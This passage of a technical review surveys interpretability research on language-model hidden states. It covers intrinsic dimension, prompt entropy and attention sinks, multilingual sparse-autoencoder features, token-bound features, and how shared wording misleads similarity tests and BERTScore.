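### Expansion or compression?

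Valeriani and colleagues had already linked abstract information to a low dimension, but mostly in models of proteins and images. The three studies differ in what they compare:

| Study | Each point is | Measure of spread | Where abstract properties stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The last token of a text | Intrinsic dimension | From the peak onwards |
| Valeriani and colleagues | The average over a whole sequence | Intrinsic dimension | In the low after the peak |
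| Skean and colleagues | One token of a prompt | Prompt entropy | In the middle layers |

In the largest protein model that Valeriani and colleagues tested, the dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the network and then fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the rest. They measured the share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives, which have similar structures but very different sequences. This share grew during the peak, reached about 0.8 in the layers of low dimension, and fell to 0.4 in the last layer. In image models, neighbours were most likely to show the same kind of object about 40% of the way through the network, where the dimension of the two larger models had a local minimum.

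They have much less evidence from language, where they ran a preliminary test of one property, sentiment, in one model, Llama-2-70B. Sentences from film reviews were most likely to have neighbours with the same sentiment at a relative depth of 0.3, where the dimension reached the first of its two minima.

The findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. In the protein models, information about relatives accumulates during the peak, and in the decoders, most probe scores stay high after it. Both results would make sense if the layers of the peak compute abstract properties and later layers keep them. Where these properties are most prominent depends on the method used to measure them. A trained probe learns which directions to use and can ignore the others, whereas a nearest-neighbour test uses every direction to calculate distance. At the peak, a probe might easily read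 a review's sentiment even though the review's nearest neighbours share its topic or wording instead. If later layers removed some of the variation in topic and wording, sentiment would have more effect on the distances without becoming any easier for a probe to read.

Averaging may also matter. The last token's hidden state is used to predict the next token, so it can vary in ways that have little to do with the text as a whole. Averaging over all positions dilutes this variation and favours properties that many tokens share, such as sentiment. Cheng and colleagues name both averaging and the nearest-neighbour test as possible reasons for the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the dimension without changing the shape of the curve, but they used an image network of a different type. A better test would compare last-token and averaged vectors from the same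 decoder on the same texts.

The choice of texts could also contribute. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) examined reasoning tasks that applied the same rules to two non-overlapping vocabularies. In the middle layers, the intrinsic dimension fell while the rules became easier to probe and the representations of the two vocabularies became more alike. Problems built on a few rules differ little once a model has extracted those rules, so the dimension would be expected to fall. Ordinary text has no such small set, and its dimension can rise as the model works out more about each passage.

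### One very long vector

A simpler explanation for the conflict is that prompt entropy describes how far the tokens within one prompt spread out, whereas the intrinsic dimension in Cheng and colleagues' study describes how different texts spread out. Tokens within each prompt could draw together while the prompts move apart.

In many decoders, entropy can fall without the tokens' hidden states drawing together. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the drop to the first token, usually a marker that opens every text. In the middle layers, its hidden state can become hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. If one of the two perpendicular vectors from the example above becomes 100 times as long as the other, its share of the squared length rises to 99.99% and the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.0015 bits, although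 the vectors are still at right angles.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the first token's squared length is $c$ times the total for all the other tokens, the largest share is at least

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c}{c+1}$$

so a large enough $c$ forces the entropy towards zero whatever the other tokens do. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bounds from their theorem nearly matched the measured values. They also intervened in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The long vector did not develop, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

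The drop in prompt entropy is therefore weak evidence that the model has condensed the content of a text. This problem doesn't apply to the intrinsic dimension at the last token, because that measurement leaves out the first token's vector. The two measures diverge widely in Llama-3-8B. The first token's vector is extremely long in almost every layer, so entropy is low nearly throughout, while the intrinsic dimension rises and falls between about layers 7 and 20.

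Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think that compression helps with embedding tasks. The decoders they tested did best on these tasks at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75. But they report only how their intervention affects entropy, attention and vector length, not how it affects embedding performance. Their case would be much stronger if they showed that the middle layers become worse at embedding without the long vector.

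### Brain scans and the question of cause

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) compared the layers of four decoders with human brain activity. Three people listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner, and a linear model predicted their brain activity from each layer's hidden states. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension gave better predictions, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 between intrinsic dimension and prediction performance. In OPT-1.3B, the best layer was 17 of 24, which is also where the tuned lens began to predict the next token much more accurately. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Cheng and Antonello take these results as evidence of two phases, one that builds up a description of the text and one that turns it into a prediction.

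*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses hidden states for image captions to predict brain activity in visual perception, and finds that prediction is best in the layers after the high-dimensional phase rather than at the peak.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Dimension, probe accuracy and the fit with brain activity all change with depth, and two quantities that both rise towards the middle of a network will correlate even if neither affects the other. Nobody in these studies changed the dimension of a decoder's layer and then measured what happened to its representation of syntax or meaning. Baroni and colleagues came closest, by deleting one layer at a time. In four of their six models, deleting a layer within the peak was especially likely to change the predicted next token for the flat and nested sentences. This suggests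 that those layers matter for such sentences, but not that their high dimension is the reason.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, intervened on a speech model by training one of its layers to predict brain activity better. This increased both the layer's intrinsic dimension and its semantic information. To test whether high dimension alone was enough to predict brain activity, they also generated random features for the words in the podcasts. The correlation of these features with brain activity levelled off at about 0.04 once they had more than 150 dimensions. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension, so the high dimension is probably a by-product of the features those models have learned.

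## Features shared across words and languages

Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions hidden states vary in, but not what those directions represent. Researchers try to identify what directions represent with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few features, or directions, chosen from many thousands. They then check which texts activate each feature. Some features activate for "small" in English, French and Chinese, which is strong evidence of an abstract representation, but many others activate for little more than a single token.

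### Splitting a hidden state into features

In a notation close to that of Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, the autoencoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list of activations $f$, and then uses them to build a copy $\hat{h}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features contribute nothing to a given hidden state. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with its length fixed at 1. There are far more features than numbers in the hidden state. One widely used set for the smallest GPT-2 has 24,576 features per layer for hidden states of 768 numbers. The standard training loss is

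$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises activity so that the autoencoder uses few features at a time. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

This loss favors features that can reconstruct hidden states with a small total activation, whether or not those features are meaningful. For example, two features along the axes can reconstruct a hypothetical hidden state (3, 1) with activations of 3 and 1, which add up to 4. One feature that points straight at (3, 1) needs an activation of only 3.16. If that state is common in the training text, the autoencoder lowers its loss by giving it a feature of its own, even if the state represents only the word "the".

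Researchers therefore need a way to tell features tied to one token from abstract ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) take the texts that activate a feature most strongly and calculate the share of its activation that falls on each token. The entropy of these shares, calculated with the same formula as prompt entropy, measures how widely the feature's activation is spread across tokens. A feature that fires only on "small" scores 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens scores 3 bits. High entropy shows that a feature isn't tied to one token, but the tokens it fires on may have nothing in common. Translations provide a stricter test, because a feature that fires on a sentence and its Chinese translation, but not on unrelated sentences, is very unlikely to be responding to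 the wording.

### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers when prompted for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of its hidden states. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer, then removed the weak connections.

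The three graphs are similar. At the word for "small", some early features respond to the idea of size, and many others seem to respond only to the word itself. At the opening quotation mark that ends the prompt, features in the first few layers indicate the language, and features in the middle layers indicate that the next word should be an antonym. The antonym and size features together activate features for "large", and language-specific features then select the word for it in the right language. The embedding of a quotation mark contains nothing about size or opposites, so the layers must have added that information.

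Twenty of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual were active in all three prompts. This overlap is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose these groups after seeing that their features fire in many languages. Only 10 of the 27 mattered enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

Their interventions are better evidence. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the size features with heat features, again from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that changing a few features in the final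 layers can also switch the output language.

The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed, so the experiment shows their effect only at an unnatural strength. The graphs also omit an important step, because the antonym features work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method cannot trace. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

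### How much the features overlap at each depth

To see whether this sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set of features that fired anywhere in a paragraph, $A$, and in its translation, $B$, and measured their overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline. Features near the input and output were highly language-specific, while those in the middle layers were shared much more. Overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic, the larger model shares more than twice as much between languages as the smaller one. Comparing only two models can't show whether the difference is due to their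 size or their training.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that overlap also increases with the length of the text. To check whether this was just because each feature has more chances to fire by accident in a longer text, the researchers compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, and then only the last. The last sentences were not longer on average, but they overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less. The model therefore seems to build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, so tests on single sentences may underestimate how much it shares between languages. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

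Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated the effects of script, language and wording in the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and one can convert between them without changing a word. Karne compared the features active at the last token of 300 sentences:

| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap |
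|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

The autoencoders in this study use about 10 to 20 features at a time. If two sentences activate 15 features each, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about eight, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. For the English–Russian paraphrases, overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) finds a similar pattern for features that respond to toxic text. These features overlap most in the middle layers, though the amount varies by language pair.

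A shared feature may not work equally well in every language. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic or meaning. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. They also failed to fire on Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin Serbian. The comparison with English exaggerates the problem because Karne used English and Russian to select the features, but this bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts.

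### English words in the middle layers

Earlier researchers had found signs of a shared representation without using features. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 prompts such as a list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the correct Chinese word, "花", and its English equivalent, "flower". The prompt contained no English, but English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training data and Chinese only 0.13%.

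In the 80-layer model, the lens showed nothing useful up to layer 40. The entropy of its output was around 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform choice among all 32,000 tokens. From layers 41 to 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits, and the English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became the more probable of the two in the last ten layers. The pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, because the probability of the Chinese word then rose alongside that of the English one.

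Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that the concept of a flower lies closer to "flower" than to "花" because the model learned mostly from English. They reject the view that the model translates its input into English, processes it, and translates the result back, because hidden states in the middle layers point mostly in directions that have little effect on the scores of any output token. By their measure, the hidden states' closeness to the vocabulary vectors stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose multilingual features for "large" often affect the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages.

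*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on ordinary text and on models with different training data. It compared the cosine similarity of translations with that of mismatched sentences, using 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs. The difference was largest in the middle layers of all four models. When Llama-3 read Chinese Wikipedia, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, read English, the Chinese translation had the higher probability.

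BLOOM's training data is more evenly balanced between languages. In its middle layers, the lens showed no dominant language and mostly returned meaningless symbols, but the representations of translations were still more similar than those of mismatched sentences. A model can therefore share representations between languages even if those representations don't resemble the words of any one language.

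In arithmetic, too, the hidden states for "5+3" were more similar to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other answers. Wu and colleagues also used English number words to push Llama-2 and Llama-3 towards a smaller number partway through a sum. Instead of completing "4=1+" with "3", a model would then write "2+1", giving the correct equation "4=1+2+1". At the best intervention strength, this worked more than 90% of the time. Later layers had evidently used the changed value and not just copied an English word to the output.

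In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) question whether any layers are independent of language. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama-3.2-1B, using 400,000 sentences available in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They then averaged the results for all the sentences in each language to get its centre. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 16 layers, between 98% and 99% of Portuguese and Spanish sentences, and 99% of French ones, were closest to the centre of their own language. Martins and Dunn conclude that language, not content, dominates every layer.

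Their test shows that language remains easy to read, but not that it outweighs content. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its language:

$$h = m + \ell$$

Averaging the representations of thousands of Spanish sentences cancels most of their differences in meaning and leaves what they share because they are in Spanish. Even a small language component can then place each sentence near the centre for its language. Wu and colleagues instead subtract the similarity of mismatched sentences, which removes most of the effect of language and leaves meaning. The two results are compatible. The middle layers probably contain information about both meaning and language, since a model that has to answer in Spanish needs to represent the language somewhere.

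### Features that stay close to tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that many features mainly reflect which tokens are common. They compared the hidden states at the end of 38,000 prompts with the hidden states the same model produces for single tokens without context. In every model and layer they tested, each prompt's hidden state had a very high cosine similarity to that of some single token, and the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest match. In GPT-2, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the whole prompt.

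This finding suggests that much of a hidden state can be predicted from nearby tokens, so training an autoencoder strongly favors features that represent those tokens. It doesn't show that the embedding is preserved through the layers, because the single-token states have also passed through them, and rogue dimensions may inflate the similarity.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of the features in a popular set for GPT-2 reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In the eighth of the model's 12 layers, 24% of the features did not respond to any single token. A few of these also did not respond to common sequences of up to six tokens, and the researchers describe those few as more semantically interesting.

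Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a table with one vector per token:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The term $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ adds a fixed vector for the current token $t$, so the features only have to describe what the context changes. The share of features that fired on any single token fell below 5%. Dooms and Wilhelm also blindly rated 20 features from each autoencoder on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding the lookup table raised the standard autoencoder's average from 1.1 to 2.9. The sample is tiny, but GPT-2 was the same throughout, so the table must account for any real difference.

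In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter definition of a token-bound feature. Among the 20 tokens that activate the feature most, the top token must be a complete word and must activate it at least 30% more strongly than the next, and one word and its variants must make up at least 60% of the list. Only 364 of the 294,912 features across all layers of the smallest GPT-2 qualified, and 91% of these were in layer 0, which Cho and colleagues interpret as encoding token identity before attention mixes positions. Without the complete-word rule, the number rises to 4,227. Estimates of how many features are token-bound therefore depend heavily on the definition.

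To test whether models use such features, Cho and colleagues deleted them one at a time:

$$h' = h - f_i\, d_i$$

The experiment used features whose direction closely matched the embedding of one token. In 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer of a particular model and autoencoder, deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for that token significantly more than deleting a comparable feature did. In two Gemma models, the drop was larger in late layers, averaging 0.04 to 0.26 in the last quarter of the layers. A drop of 0.26 reduces the token's odds against any unaffected token by about 23%, so "necessary" here means that the feature contributes to the score, not that the model fails without it.

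Part of the late effect arises because Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. A feature that resembles a token's embedding therefore also points towards that token at the output, so removing the feature near the end of the model lowers the token's score almost automatically. Cho and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing against a group of features that resemble embeddings equally well, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

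Deletions in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as deletions in late layers did. But these models have 26 layers, and a layer in the first quarter has about eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. The total would differ by roughly that much even if every later layer were disrupted equally. Early deletions clearly spread, but it is less clear that they do more damage to each layer they reach.

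### Readable features in untrained models

Heap and colleagues studied how much the features that sparse autoencoders find depend on the model's training. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model read the texts that activated the feature and wrote an explanation. It then used this explanation to try to distinguish tokens that activated the feature from tokens that didn't.

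In many cases, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. Without that change, a random network receives the same vector for "dog" every time and processes it with the same weights. The hidden state at "dog" therefore remains recognisable, and an autoencoder can find a readable "dog" feature even in an untrained model.

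Entropy did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, features spread over more tokens in deeper layers, while in random models they stayed concentrated on one or a few. However, entropy was also high in the control, where the features meant nothing. A good explanation and a wide spread of tokens suggest abstraction only in combination, and Heap and colleagues mostly averaged the two separately.

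The random-weights control undermines claims that a layer contains abstract features simply because people or language models can describe them, but it is much less of a problem for the multilingual results. Random weights wouldn't be expected to give "small" and "小" similar representations. If translations overlap more than unrelated texts do, that almost certainly requires training, at least when the texts don't share names or numbers. But the overlap could come from the trained embeddings, which may already place translations near each other. The best control would keep the trained embeddings, randomise the layers and measure the overlap between translations at each depth. Interventions that change "small" to "hot" in three languages are even harder to explain away, because a random model gives no sensible answer to change.

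### Where a feature appears and where a method finds it

A feature first detected at layer 20 may have been present at layer 10 in a form that the method missed. Using the logit lens on Llama-2-70B, Wendler and colleagues could read "flower" only from about layer 41 onwards. The lens detects a concept only once it points towards output tokens, so this layer is an upper limit on where the concept first appears. Karne's features overlap most in the lower-middle layers of Gemma, where a lens might show little, but the comparison is loose because the models differ.

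The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how it is trained. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained several autoencoders on the same texts and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. In the one that reconstructed individual hidden states, 17.2% of features passed a test for high-level meaning, compared with 34.8% in the one that reconstructed averages over 32 to 512 tokens. To pass, a feature needed most of its strongest examples to share a concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain. In texts without obvious cue words such as "wait", the second autoencoder also detected 66% of the places where a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another, compared with under 5% for the first. A researcher using only the first might have concluded that this layer barely represents such changes.

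The autoencoder's training language can have a similar effect. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English represent connections between languages weakly or not at all. Low overlap between languages in a layer may therefore result from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

Another way to look for new features is to compare neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that 86.8% of the features in layer 0 had no close match in layer 1, whereas only 16% of layer 1's features had none in layer 2. Each layer's features came from a separate autoencoder, so some mismatches may arise because two autoencoders divided the same information differently. But that should affect every pair of layers, so it can't easily explain why mismatches are so much more common between the first two. The first layer probably creates many new features,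 but we can't tell which ones from the match rate alone.

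## Same words, different meaning: how far surface form persists

A feature that fires for "small" in three languages may be only a minor part of the hidden states it appears in, with most of the rest still depending on the wording. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues gave several recent models a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence with much the same words but a different meaning, then checked at every layer which two had the closest representations. Shared words caused errors at all depths, and the layers around the middle, which other studies rank among the best at representing meaning, did especially badly.

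### A test with three sentences

One of their triplets is about a motorcycle:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Anchor | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. |
| Paraphrase | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
| Distractor | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. |

Each sentence needs a single vector. Rizwan and colleagues use either the average of the hidden states at all its tokens or the hidden state at its last token, scaled to a length of 1. Distances between such vectors rank pairs of sentences exactly as cosine similarity would. A layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor $a$ and the paraphrase $p$ are closer to each other than either is to the distractor $x$. If $D_l$ is the distance at layer $l$, the success rate over $N$ triplets is

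$$\text{SR}_l = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(a,p,x)} \mathbf{1}\big[\, D_l(a,p) < \min\{D_l(a,x),\, D_l(p,x)\} \,\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If the three distances came in random order, the success rate would be one third. A rate well below that means that shared words make the wrong pair closer. A rate near one third could mean that the layer represents little of the meaning, but the study counts every failure as lexical influence. Running the same test with distractors that share few words would have helped to separate these two explanations.

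The motorcycle triplet comes from SugarCrepe++, a set of about 4,750 triplets of photo captions. In *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the paraphrases, which two experts then corrected. Some distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation. Others swap two objects or attributes, so that a child who holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake becomes a child who looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake.

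The second dataset is CounterFact, the source of the factual prompts in the token erasure experiments. Its distractors express the same relation for a different person. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". This test is easier because a model can succeed by matching the name. In this example, the paraphrase also shares more words with the anchor (three) than the distractor does (two).

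Rizwan and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They also tested two text-embedding models, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings: Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, a modified Gemma 3 in which every token can attend to the text before and after it.

### Where shared words mislead

The Llama and Gemma models became more reliable at separating paraphrases from distractors only in their later layers. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions had almost the same success rates up to about the middle of the network, after which the instruction-tuned versions improved faster. Instruction tuning therefore seems to affect mainly the later layers, but errors on SugarCrepe++ remained common even there.

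The text-embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++ they did well when the distractor changed the main object, but much worse when it changed only attributes or relations. Dumpala and colleagues had already found large differences between types of distractor in older text-embedding models. They tested only each model's finished vector, with a criterion equivalent to the one above. Some of their success rates, in percent:

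| Change in the distractor | Humans | BGE-small | Sentence-T5-XL | E5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 97 | 94 | 91 | 97 |
| Attribute replaced | 98 | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| Relation replaced | 97 | 76 | 75 | 81 |
| Attributes swapped | 93 | 24 | 49 | 38 |
| Objects swapped | 97 | 16 | 47 | 33 |

The human participants had to pick the odd caption out of three. Swaps are by far the hardest for the models, because the distractor has nearly the same words as the anchor in a different order. BGE-small scores 16% on swapped objects, well below chance, so shared words do make its vectors more similar. E5-Mistral, a much larger model, only reaches chance. The models make far fewer errors when an attribute or relation is replaced, which suggests that they mainly struggle to represent which object has which property or role.

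However, sentences that share more words don't always have more similar hidden states. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared questions with their paraphrases and with unrelated questions chosen for their similar wording. The unrelated questions shared more words with the originals (an average overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for the paraphrases), but the paraphrases' hidden states were significantly closer to those of the originals. A question about a different subject is probably easier to tell apart from the original than a caption that changes "inside" to "outside".

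### Token identity across the full depth

To see whether these errors occur where hidden states still identify the tokens, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on text from Wikipedia. The probe transforms the hidden state $h$ at one position and compares the result with the embedding $e_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{score}(v) = \cos(W_l h + b_l,\; e_v)$$

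Training adjusts the matrix $W_l$ and the vector $b_l$ so that the correct token gets the highest score. $W_l$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves $h$ unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting value.

Token identity was easiest to read in the earliest layers and hardest in roughly the middle half of the network. It then became somewhat easier to read before getting harder again near the output. The lexeme probes in 25 models showed mostly a decline from start to end, but the published comparison gives only a few depths per model, so it could miss a temporary recovery.

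The model retains the tokens despite the dip, since Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct the exact text from the hidden states. The dip may partly reflect a change in how the hidden states encode them. Each probe has to learn a matrix with millions of entries, typically from only about 150,000 tokens, so it should do best where hidden states still resemble the embeddings.

Two sentences with the same words can have similar vectors whatever format the model uses to encode those words. If the model re-encodes "motorcycle" in the same way in both captions, the captions stay close together, but a probe that relies on the old format will struggle to identify the word. This could explain why shared words cause the most errors where tokens are hardest to identify.

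### The dip around the middle

Rizwan and colleagues used tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark to test whether the middle layers represent less about tokens because they represent more about meaning. In classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and deciding whether two texts match, scores rose over the early layers, fell around the middle and recovered near the top. In the text-embedding models, scores around the middle were closer to flat. Reranking scores stayed almost constant with depth, and clustering scores mostly rose, though unevenly.

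A separate test on word senses in Gemma-3-12B also showed a dip, but there the later layers did no better than the early ones. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the later layers lose detail about individual words as they come to represent the sentence as a whole.

Token identity and meaning are both hard to read from layers at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6. This conflicts with Skean and colleagues, who find that the best layers are near the middle of decoders and link their quality to low prompt entropy. In Rizwan and colleagues' models, these layers include the point where entropy is lowest and the start of the rise that follows. The best layers in these models are usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

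Entropy does not seem to cause the dip either. KaLM's entropy stays roughly constant with depth, yet its scores also stall around the middle layers.

Other studies also disagree about the best depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best layers between 0.25 and 0.75 of the model's depth, a range wide enough to include a peak on either side of a dip at 0.5. But their result conflicts with peaks in the last few layers, because their best layers outperformed early and late ones by 10 to 20%.

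*ReverseEOL* (2026), by contrast, asks models to summarise a text in one word and uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The second-to-last layer was best or close to best for sentence similarity in three 7-billion-parameter decoders. In *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), embeddings from Llama-2-7B improved fairly smoothly up to the late-middle layers, while those from Qwen3-8B dipped slightly past the middle on most tasks and then recovered. These embeddings come from the values that attention heads copy between positions, not from the hidden states, so they support a dip only indirectly.

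Acevedo and colleagues found high similarity between paraphrases in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, which is compatible with Rizwan and colleagues' results. The similarity score compares each paraphrase with a large set of ordinary sentences, few of which share most of its words. A layer could therefore easily distinguish a sentence about a motorcycle from one about a traveler at an inn, but fail to distinguish two sentences that differ only in using "inside" or "outside".

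### Possible explanations

The choice of tasks probably explains only part of the conflict. Skean and colleagues left retrieval out of their average and included clustering and reranking, which show no dip, but their 32 tasks include ten of the 15 that Rizwan and colleagues list. The difference in models is a more likely explanation, because neither Skean and colleagues nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report results for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Running the same code on both sets of models would settle this.

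On CounterFact, averaged sentence vectors did consistently better than last-token vectors, possibly because the prompts are unfinished sentences that can end in different words. In the example above, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from" but the paraphrase ends in "to", so the last-token test compares the anchor with the distractor at the same word and with the paraphrase at a different one. The gap was usually smaller on SugarCrepe++, where most captions end in a full stop.

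Averaging has a different problem in decoders. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) shows that the causal mask gives two sentences with the same beginning identical hidden states there. "A motorcycle is parked" therefore contributes the same vectors to the anchor and the distractor at every layer, however well the model represents the rest. When the researchers gave the model each sentence twice and averaged only the beginning of the second copy, the vectors did reflect differences later in the sentence. The causal mask can't fully explain the errors, though, because KaLM and the encoder BGE-small make errors without one.

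The very long vector at the first token, which lowers prompt entropy in many decoders, could also explain why averaged vectors dip in the middle layers while last-token vectors mostly level off. Suppose the average includes a start marker with the vector (1000, 0, 0), and consider three invented sentences:

| Sentence | Vector of each other token | Sum including the marker |
|---|---|---|
| A, five tokens | (0, 1, 0) | (1000, 5, 0) |
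| B, ten tokens | (0, 1, 0) | (1000, 10, 0) |
| C, five tokens | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (1000, 4, 3) |

A and B have the same content, and their averages would be identical without the marker. With the marker, and after scaling the averages to length 1, the distance from A to B is about 0.005, while the distance from A to C is 0.003. The marker makes sentences of the same length look more alike. This favours the distractor, because it usually has the same length as the anchor and the paraphrase often doesn't.

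This would also fit the recovery in later layers, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that the other tokens' vectors start to grow at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.6. But it can't explain the token-identity results, because each probe reads one position at a time. It also can't explain the plateau in the text-embedding models, because Rizwan and colleagues used the last token for those models on the benchmark. A simple check would be to leave the first token out of the average.

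A trained classifier might distinguish "inside" from "outside" at layers where the triplet test fails, by using information that similarity obscures. The dip also appears in the classification tasks, which use a trained classifier, so raw similarity does not fully explain it. But those tasks mostly involve topics, intentions and toxicity rather than distinctions like "inside" versus "outside".

### Does similarity show what the model uses?

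Errors in similarity directly affect software that compares texts by their hidden states. BERTScore, a common measure for judging summaries, matches each token in one text with the token in the other whose hidden state is most similar, then averages these similarities. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a distractor that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

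Rizwan and colleagues evidently compared the real summaries with the articles, because those summaries averaged only 0.65 and a summary compared with itself would score 1. People more often use BERTScore to compare a new summary with a human-written one, and few summaries are as misleading as these distractors, so the 64% doesn't estimate how often BERTScore fails in practice.

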